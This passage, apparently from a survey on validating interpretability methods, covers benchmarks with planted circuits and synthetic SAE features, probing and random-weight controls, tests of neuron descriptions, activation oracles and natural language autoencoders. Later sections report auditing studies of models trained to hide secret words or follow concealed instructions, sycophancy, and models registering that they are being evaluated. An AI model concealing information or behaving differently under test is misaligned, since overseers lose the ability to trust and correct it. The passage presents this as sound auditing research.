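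In compiled networks, unlike trained ones, most weights and activations are zero and no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The counting program still worked with 6 dimensions. A compressed sorting program also sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction). The original used a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, while the compressed version seemed to use a single number. Even after this limited training, the original program was no longer a fully correct description of how the network worked.

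### Networks trained to contain a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained networks to contain a circuit chosen in advance. They assigned each step of a program to an attention head or MLP in a new transformer, then trained the transformer with three penalties. The first was for wrong answers. The second used interchange interventions, which replace a part's activation with its activation on a different input. If the matching replacement in the program changes the program's answer from 3 to 5, the network's answer must also change to 5. The third applied whenever a replacement outside the circuit changed the network's answer. Without it, parts outside the circuit ended up helping to compute the answer.

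Gupta and colleagues' collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of a circuit from earlier research. They score a circuit-finding method by comparing the connections it selects with the true ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

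ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts, on the 16 networks in the benchmark's main evaluation (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which relied heavily on circuits that people had found by hand, did not establish which method was better. When a method disagrees with a hand-found circuit, the error may be in the circuit rather than the method. The benchmark is still in use, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes it alongside a set of 121 RASP programs that GPT-4 generated.

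The planted circuits also may not be entirely true, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. When they replaced activations with their averages, only parts inside the circuit affected the output, but when they set activations to zero, parts outside it mattered too. Training had stopped the outside parts from varying in ways that change the answer, but those parts can still add a constant that the rest of the network depends on. However, Gupta and colleagues note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

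### Synthetic activations with known features

The InterpBench networks each perform one small task, so they have too few features to test an SAE properly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, dispense with the network and generate the activations directly. Each activation is

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b,

where the dᵢ are 16,384 known feature directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the cᵢ are their strengths and b is a constant. On average about 34 of the strengths are above zero. Some features are far more common than others, and some tend to occur together. Most belong to hierarchies, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when its parent, "dog", is active.

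Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score the recovered directions by pairing dictionary entries with true features, one to one, to maximise their total similarity. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. A separate F1 score measures whether each entry is active on the same samples as the feature it matches best, penalising both false alarms and misses.

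The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88, while classifiers trained on the true labels of the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The SAEs had only 4,096 dictionary entries, too few to give every feature its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size on the grounds that real language models have more features than any SAE has entries. The classifiers' scores show that the features could be detected more accurately, although the classifiers had the advantage of labels.

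The benchmark also showed that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while matching the true features poorly. Researchers often judge an SAE by its explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that it reconstructs. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose dictionary entries one at a time, had the highest explained variance but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs' explained variance rose further and their matches got worse, because they were using the overlap between features to improve reconstruction. On a real model, where the true features are unknown, the higher explained variance would have looked like an improvement.

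### Which benchmark scores track true quality

Researchers score SAEs on real activations with indirect tests, and the standard collection of these tests is SAEBench. Sparse probing measures how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept, such as a text's language, from a few dictionary entries. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the entries most important to one classifier and compares the damage to that classifier with the damage to classifiers for related classes. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher removes the entries associated with gender.

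*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines whether these tests give better SAEs higher scores. Chanin built versions of the tests for the synthetic data and applied them to 35 trained SAEs and a perfect SAE made from the true features. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC, where 1 would mean that the test ranked the SAEs in the correct order.

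| Test | Correlation with MCC | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 16 entries, on combinations of features | +0.82 | On single features, almost every SAE scores above 0.99 |
| TPP, removing 10 entries | −0.03 | No relation to quality at the usual setting |
| SCR, removing 10 entries | +0.65 | Ranks the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones |
| SCR, removing 500 entries | −0.64 | Better SAEs score worse |

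Chanin advises against using TPP or SCR. On activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell during training when the test removed 500 entries, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Sparse probing is the most trustworthy of the three, but it saturates, and SAEs that scored above 0.99 on it had MCC values from 0.56 to 0.79.

Scores also vary randomly. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be meaningful. For sparse probing with one entry, this threshold was 0.035. A newer version that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 lowered it to 0.004, but even that version had trouble distinguishing similar SAEs. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, only 7 of 34 measures reliably told them apart. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, and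 Matching Pursuit SAEs had improved reconstruction without finding the right features.

Chanin could not check two other SAEBench tests against true features. In one, a language model describes when an entry is active and then predicts its activity from the description. The other, RAVEL, checks whether editing one fact about something, such as which country Paris is in, leaves other facts about it unchanged. The synthetic data has no text to describe and no language model to edit, so it can't be used to check whether high scores on these tests reflect good features, though they may well do so.

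### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

A control keeps the whole procedure but removes what the method is supposed to detect. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, did this for probes. A powerful probe might learn to label words as nouns or verbs without much help from the network. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. "Love" might always count as a noun, whatever the sentence. The probe can do well only by memorising the words, so they defined

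selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Linear probes labelled parts of speech about as accurately as probes with hidden layers, and they were more selective. Barez and colleagues explain that when selectivity is low, researchers cannot tell whether the probe has relied on spurious features.

Critics objected to the choice of control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving each word one fixed random label makes the task artificially easy and nothing like language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring a probe by how compactly it lets someone encode the labels, which takes the effort of learning into account. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that seemed the most selective by other tests reached 74% on random labels,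 only about 20 points below its score on real ones, which would have made it the least selective by Hewitt and Liang's measure. The paper questions whether random labels guarantee that the network's activations don't help. An activation usually reveals which word it came from, and in this control the word determines the label.

A control's usefulness therefore depends on exactly what it shuffles. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the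 same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they had detected more than position.

Another control is to replace the network's weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this in 2018 for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. If a method highlights the same parts when the weights are random, its maps cannot be showing what the classifier learned. Some widely used methods failed this test.

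In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same check on SAEs. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the activations and had a language model describe a sample of the dictionary entries. In many settings, especially with larger models, the descriptions predicted activity about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. Accuracy fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time the word occurred.

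A random network still receives real text, and each word always enters it as the same list of numbers. An SAE entry can therefore respond to "river" even if the network has learned nothing about rivers, and the description "active on the word river" would still be correct. Heap and colleagues found that entries from random networks tended to respond to one or a few words. In trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which fits the idea that they detect more abstract properties. The usual scores did not reflect this difference. Earlier studies had found clear gaps between trained and random networks, but they used one-layer transformers and models trained on chess.

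If a probe can read "French" from both a trained network and an untrained one, the information is present in both. The random-network control rules out only the conclusion that training put it there. Other tests can also succeed on untrained networks. For example, with a flexible enough alignment map, an untrained language model can appear to implement a chosen algorithm perfectly.

### Trained SAEs against random baselines

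Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used both checks in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They tested four types of SAE, giving each 3,200 dictionary entries and the correct number of active features, so the set-up did not prevent any SAE from recovering all the features.

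When every feature was equally common, the TopK type recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. A feature counted as found if some entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much rarer than others, which is more realistic. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three 7–9%. The features they recovered were almost all among the most common.

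These figures are much worse than the SynthSAEBench results, partly because the task is harder. It has 32 features for every dimension, compared with about 21 in SynthSAEBench, and every rare feature an SAE misses lowers the recovery rate. The rarest appear about once in 300,000 samples. But TopK's success with equally common features shows that the other designs missed features that an SAE can find.

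The choice of set-up can change which SAE looks best. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general features before specific ones, were the best of the five types they tested. Korznikov and colleagues later ran four SAEs on the same benchmark, and Matryoshka came last. The two groups used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery.

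For real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by restricting what an SAE can learn. With a frozen decoder, the dictionary directions stay fixed at random values. With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. With a frozen encoder, the weights that detect when each entry should be active stay random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the dictionary directions. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

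| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability score measures how well a written description predicts an entry's activity. TopK's advantage on synthetic data did not carry over, as its restricted versions were again competitive with the trained one.

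The summary makes the baselines look stronger than any one of them is, because its probing score comes from the frozen decoder and its editing score from the soft-frozen decoder. In tests on two SAE types and three layers of two models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing, 20 of 30 for editing and all 30 for explained variance.

The baselines also learn a good deal. Interpretability and probing both depend on when an entry is active, which the encoder determines, and two of the baselines have fully trained encoders. With a random encoder, only about 30% of entries scored above 0.7 for interpretability, so the 0.87 must come from a baseline with a trained encoder. The soft-frozen decoder is not very random either. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a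 similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has almost no chance of aligning closely with a given feature, but it can still learn a substantial part of one.

Some of the close results may come from tests that cannot separate good SAEs from bad ones. The probing gap of 0.03 is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin found necessary for comparing two single scores, though Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three training runs. In Llama 3 8B, one baseline failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at the 50% expected from guessing. It still scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE, so an editing score near 0.5 in that model is very weak evidence that an SAE is good.

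The study refutes the common inference that an SAE with good reconstruction, readable entries and successful edits must have found the features the network uses. SAEs with important parts fixed at or near random values can get similar scores. This doesn't show that trained SAEs find nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE, using several random seeds and reporting the gap on each test separately. Those gaps would be easier to interpret with the 113-dataset version of sparse probing.

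### Whether planted structure resembles learned structure

The main objection to testing on known answers is that a method may find planted structure but fail on the structure that training produces. A compiled network keeps its variables in separate dimensions, which makes them easy to find. SynthSAEBench assumes, as SAEs do, that every feature is a straight direction. More realistic tests only partly solve the problem, because designers become less certain of the answer as the network learns more freely. The compressed sorting program, for example, no longer matched its source code exactly. Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a full-sized language model, but that doesn't tell them how the model produces it.

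One reply is that these tests are a minimum bar. Lindner and colleagues say that a good result on compiled networks is not a full validation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a failure on their data is still informative. An SAE's defenders can explain poor results on a language model by saying that the model's features may not be straight directions, but this can't explain a failure on data whose features were constructed as straight directions.

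A method can also fail a test with known answers because the test network is unusual. Gupta and colleagues found that their training procedure left the InterpBench networks with very small gradients (the gradient measures how much the output changes when an internal value changes slightly). That could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly on InterpBench, and those methods might do better on ordinary networks. Before rejecting a method, researchers need to check that the test network has the properties the method relies on.

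Another reply is to measure how closely the artificial test cases resemble real networks. The weights of InterpBench networks are distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks, and ACDC's results on InterpBench networks are closer to its results on ordinary networks than its results on compiled networks are. SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns already seen in language models, including SAEs' tendency to do worse than supervised classifiers. But researchers can check only the resemblances they think of, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

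Varying the planted structure also helps. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed how common, correlated and hierarchical the features were, Matryoshka SAEs generally stayed ahead on recovery and Matching Pursuit SAEs on reconstruction. When Chanin made the same changes to test SCR at its usual setting, SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, so testing only the most favourable version would have made SCR look excellent.

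Random controls largely avoid this objection, because researchers can run them on the network they want to map. To test whether unit U represents French, they could shuffle the language labels among texts of similar length and topic, repeat the analysis on a copy of the model with random weights, and compare edits to U with equally large edits in random directions. These controls would not reveal what the method had missed, so researchers would also need to test it on a system with a known answer.

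## Testing written descriptions of neurons and features

Even a method that finds planted structure and passes its random controls will produce some bad descriptions, so researchers also have to test the descriptions. A description such as "active on French text" is a prediction about when a unit will be active. Researchers can test it by using it to pick out the passages that activate the unit, estimate the unit's activation on each token, or write new text that should activate the unit. They can also replace the unit's real activations with the estimates while the model runs.

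### Detection, simulation, synthesis and replacement

In a detection test, a judge, usually a language model, reads the description and some passages and predicts which passages activate the unit. The research group EleutherAI treats the description as a classifier. Its precision is the share of the predicted passages that activate the unit, and its recall is the share of the activating passages that the judge identifies. Suppose a feature is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad and has high recall but low precision, because it also covers "bus stop". The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow and has low recall, because it leaves out "won't stop".

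In a simulation test, which is more detailed, the judge estimates the activation on every token, and the score is usually the correlation between the estimates and the real activations. This catches descriptions that pick out the right passages but the wrong tokens. If unit U were active only on the word after a French article, such as "chat" in "le chat", the description "French text" would do well at detection, but a simulation based on it would predict activation across whole sentences. However, correlation ignores scale, so estimates half as large as the real activations still get a perfect score of 1.

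In an input-synthesis test, a language model writes passages that fit the description, and researchers check whether these activate the unit. French web pages tend to have accents, French names and French topics together, but the model can write accent-free French about baseball. If a unit described as "French text" stays inactive on such passages, the description is too broad. The test can't reveal triggers that the description leaves out, because the model isn't asked to write text containing them. It also becomes easier to pass if the model sees the activations and can keep revising, since it may eventually find a strong trigger that has little to do with the description. The share of first attempts that activate the unit is therefore a better measure.

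In a replacement test, researchers run the model with the simulated activations in place of the real ones. Let L be the model's normal prediction loss, L₀ its loss with the unit ablated, and Lₛ its loss with the simulation. The share of the damage that the simulation repairs is

(L₀ − Lₛ) / (L₀ − L).

This catches errors of scale and gives most weight to errors that affect the model's predictions. It doesn't work for a unit whose removal barely harms those predictions. Even a perfect score would show only that the description predicts the unit's activations well enough, not what those activations contribute to the output.

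### Why the strongest examples mislead

Researchers usually describe a unit by collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. If the unit is active on 10,000 passages in a corpus, the top 20 are only 0.2% of them and may not be typical. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations extend to other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the era. A list of activating texts also omits texts that fit the description but leave the unit inactive, so researchers can't use it to show that a description is too broad.

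A wrong description can score well because the test excerpts may not include text that exposes the error. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by simulation on ten excerpts, five containing the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) explain how a bad description could get a perfect score. For example, a neuron might be active on "2000" but not on "2001", yet be described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". The score will suffer only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If "2001" appears in one excerpt in 1,000, the chance of that is about 0.5%.

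Huang and colleagues therefore tested for both kinds of error. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions with simulation scores of at least 0.8. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each one in a sentence. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether the text fit the description. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

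Among these 300 descriptions, simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, which combines precision and recall. The lack of a positive relationship is partly to be expected, because the sample included only scores above 0.8, which leaves little variation. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as active. Descriptions based on the strongest activations were likely to do badly on the weakest, so the low recall may be due as much to the threshold as to the descriptions.

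They also tested whether the model used the neurons as described. For a neuron labelled "years", they could give the model "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt containing a different year, and see whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that single neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions. But a neuron passes this test only if it can change the answer by itself. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A neuron can therefore fail the test and still contribute to the answer in the way its description suggests.

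### The neuron audits of 2026

The newest results are much better. Tigges and colleagues at the company Goodfire had AI agents experiment on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron from its description reversed 73% of the restorable damage caused by ablating it. The descriptions also helped a model write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

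The 73% figure covers only what Tigges and colleagues call high-activation regimes, and it is a share of the damage that could be restored, not of all the damage. Suppose that ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and that at most 0.006 of this can be restored. A simulation that restores 0.0044 reaches 73% of that maximum but repairs only 44% of the total damage.

Focusing on strong activations is reasonable if the model depends on them most. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Activations in this model can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and they report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Their main evidence is that removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations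 raises the loss by only 2.9%.

That percentage excludes the shared expert, which processes every token. inneratom-ai explains that the test kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left the shared expert unchanged. If the shared expert is included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12% was enough for the same loss, so the model can still do without most activations.

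In the 23-model test, the number of neurons needed per token rose from the smallest to the largest model in Gemma 3 and in the other three families of dense models, meaning those without experts. The number rose about sixfold in Qwen3, 2.3-fold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in Granite, though these families cover different ranges of size. Explaining one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would take descriptions of about 286,000 neurons.

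Some of the neurons' apparent clarity may also come from the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons were unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When it grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity therefore came from grouping the tokens. It hasn't repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on what the token is. For any mixture-of-experts model, a fair detection test would draw its inactive examples from tokens that reach the neuron's expert.

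Cammarata's audit of the language model Qwen3-32B concerns whether a neuron has a single job. Cammarata estimates that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, the OpenAI project that produced the GPT-2 descriptions, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. These figures aren't directly comparable because the models, the tools and the standard for "interpretable" all changed in between. For example, the Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs because a tool considered only the preceding text, when often the neuron was responding to the fact that "boat" came next.

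Better tools can correct mistakes like that one, but they also give researchers more ways to see a neuron as having one job, since its description can refer to the text before, the text after and any related offshoots. Such a description is right to the extent that it predicts activations on text that was not used to write it. inneratom-ai is planning a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

A single description may be the wrong format for a neuron with several roles. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that forcing one description on each neuron produces vague generalisations that miss specific activation patterns. Tigges and colleagues instead group a neuron's important activations into modes, according to which earlier neurons drive them and how later neurons use them. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron responds mainly to Colorado but has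 a rare mode for tornadoes. The description "Colorado" would lose almost no points on an ordinary detection test, because few of the passages would involve tornadoes. A test that samples each mode separately would reveal the omission.

A neuron's description should also cover what the neuron contributes. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so a negative activation contributes the opposite of a positive one. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron promotes the word "John" when its activation is negative, but its automated description doesn't mention John. Detection, simulation and synthesis can't reveal such omissions because they only test whether a description predicts when the neuron is active. To test a description of the output, Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron's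 output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

### Rare units and easy comparisons

A description with 95% detection accuracy can still be wrong about most of the activations it predicts if the unit is rarely active. Suppose a unit is active in 1 of every 1,000 passages, and its description correctly classifies 95% of the active passages (its sensitivity) and 95% of the inactive ones (its specificity). In 100,000 passages, the unit is active in 100, and the description correctly identifies 95 of them. It also incorrectly classifies 5% of the other 99,900 as active, which adds 4,995 false positives. Only 95 of the 5,090 predicted activations are real, or about 1.9%.

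This is not an estimate for Goodfire's descriptions, because 95% accuracy doesn't determine the two error rates. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the following combinations all give 95% accuracy.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms in 100,000 passages | Share of predicted activations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 91% | 99% | 999 | 8.3% |
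| 90.1% | 99.9% | about 100 | 47% |
| 90% | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Testing on a natural mixture of text would not make accuracy more informative, because if a unit is active only 0.1% of the time, a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right 99.9% of the time. Researchers should report the two error rates separately, along with how often the unit is active.

A low share of real activations matters when people use the description to predict whether a passage will activate the unit. In the first row, almost every "yes" prediction would be wrong. Predicting what a network will do on new text requires this kind of inference. Someone who already sees that the unit is active and looks up its description is relying on sensitivity, the share of active passages that fit the description, which is 95% in the first row.

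Detection is also easy when the active passages are mixed with random text. For the earlier feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", suppose that 2% of all passages contain "stop" and that one in twenty of those has "don't" or "won't" before it. The description "the word 'stop'" covers every active passage and wrongly includes only 1.9% of the others, so its accuracy is 99% on an even mixture of active and random passages. But across all text, the feature is inactive on 95% of the passages that match the description. The test needs near misses, such as "please stop" and "bus stop", to reveal this error.

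In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the results came from. The post suggests testing on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, strings of random words, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) and malicious prompts. Good predictions on ordinary text are not enough, because much of the interest in interpretability comes from the hope of anticipating behaviour in unfamiliar situations. As a simple baseline, the post also proposes checking whether the explanation tells us more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt would.

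### Thresholds and judges

The threshold for counting a unit as "active" affects every score, so the same description can score higher when the threshold changes. If the threshold is the 97th percentile of the unit's activations across tokens, a passage of 100 tokens will contain three active tokens on average. Unless these tokens cluster in a few passages, most passages will count as active, and the description will have to cover nearly everything. At the 99.99th percentile, no more than about one passage in a hundred will count, and a short description has a much better chance of covering the active passages.

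Cammarata says that including weaker activations mostly adds related topics and seldom makes a neuron unintelligible. Researchers also disagree about whether to set the threshold at a percentile or at a fraction of the unit's strongest activation. Cammarata is wary of applying one standard to all neurons, which is reasonable for research on individual neurons. But if researchers can choose each neuron's threshold after seeing the results, they can make almost any description look good. A fixed threshold, or a plot of the scores across many thresholds, avoids this problem.

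The judge introduces its own errors. Huang and colleagues checked their test sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, because GPT-3.5 processes text as tokens and has no direct access to their letters. A judge with this limitation could reject a correct description such as "words ending in -ough". A judge could also accept a vague description by inferring what its author probably meant.

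One control is to pair descriptions with the wrong units while keeping the judge and the test the same. When Huang and colleagues gave neurons randomly chosen descriptions, the average F1 fell from 0.56 to zero, so the original descriptions contained real information. The difference was much smaller for groups of neurons. A probe fitted to 16 neurons with similar descriptions reached an F1 of 0.73, while a probe fitted to 16 random neurons reached 0.69. With that many neurons to combine, the probe could fit almost any description.

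### Models that answer questions about activations

A neuron's description has to cover all of its activations. A newer approach uses a language model to describe the activations from a single moment. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. They record activations from the model under study, rescale them and add them to the oracle's activations at placeholder tokens in a prompt that also contains a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" They trained the oracle on about a million examples of three types: questions about a system prompt, yes/no classification tasks, and predictions of the tokens just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

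To check the answers, Karvonen and colleagues used models with known secrets. One set of models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For models that followed hidden instructions written in code, it scored 59% against 52%. The oracle had not trained on activations from any model with a secret, and it could not have copied the secret words from the text because the text did not contain them.

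Most questions don't rule out copying so well. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, in which the oracle infers the nearby text from the activations and answers from it. Because the oracle is a capable language model, it can also sometimes guess the answer. In either case, we learn nothing about the model's state from a correct answer that we couldn't have learned from the text. The answers were also often too vague to be wrong, and the oracles confidently made things up when researchers pushed them to be specific.

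Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, wrote questions that are harder to answer by text inversion. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had another model write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's words but plausibly answerable from its activations. Training an oracle on such questions made its answers more specific, though specific answers also give a judge more chances to find a false claim. In a separate test, they asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activations and 2.10 with those of the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than that of a model that was asked the same question and could read the full text.

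The choice of threshold also affects an oracle's accuracy. On a test for sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Bauer and colleagues found that it was answering "no" to almost everything. But it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct than when it wasn't, and its AUROC was 0.83. The activations had influenced these probabilities, but the cutoff between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place.

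An oracle's answers are more useful if users know which to trust. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers for each case and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed on it. Precision rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the filter left answers for only 19.4% of cases and discarded most of the correct ones. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating confidence on the same kind of task. For free-text answers, agreement among twenty samples worked best. If an auditor can list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one works better. An oracle can make the same mistake twenty times, so agreement does not guarantee a correct answer. Both studies also relied on secrets that the researchers already knew.

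### Explanations that have to reproduce the activation

Activation oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a written explanation, and a reconstructor turns the explanation back into an estimate ĥ. Training rewards explanations that make ĥ close to h. The score is the fraction of variance explained,

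FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this score shows only that an explanation contains enough information to identify the activation. A false explanation can still lead the reconstructor to the right activation, just as someone looking for "the blue house on the corner" can find the right house even if it is green. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the training objective doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even readable, and they checked their explanations in several other ways.

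The reconstructor seems to depend mainly on the ordinary meaning of the explanations rather than on a private code developed by the two models, since paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. But checks against the source text found false statements. For example, explanations of a text about Korean historical records named a particular source that the text didn't mention. Statements about a text's general theme were right more often than specific details, and statements that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved, which strongly supports Šekrst and Geld's objection.

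It therefore makes sense to judge an explanation one statement at a time, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this by deleting single statements and measuring how much worse the reconstructor's output became. Deleting true statements worsened it more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to identify which statements in a given explanation were false.

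Statements about what a model is thinking are harder to check, because no text contains the answer. One option is to edit the explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit references in the explanation to mouse references. They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". But adding the difference might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave more odd numbers than it did after a random edit. That result is harder to explain in the same way, because the edit didn't mention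 odd numbers.

Another option is to change the situation in a way that should change the model's belief. NLA explanations mentioned being under evaluation more often in test transcripts than in transcripts of real use, and less often after researchers made the tests more realistic. These results support using NLAs to compare groups of transcripts, but they don't show that any one explanation is true.

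In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested NLAs on tasks that auditors need them to do, such as revealing knowledge that a model hasn't stated, telling whether a hint misled it, and catching fabrications. They also extended the method to use activations from several layers and positions, and made other changes that reduced false statements. Scores on all their tests improved early in training, but longer training sometimes made the auditing scores worse, so an auditor shouldn't choose an NLA by its reconstruction score alone.

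## Testing causal claims by changing the network's internal states

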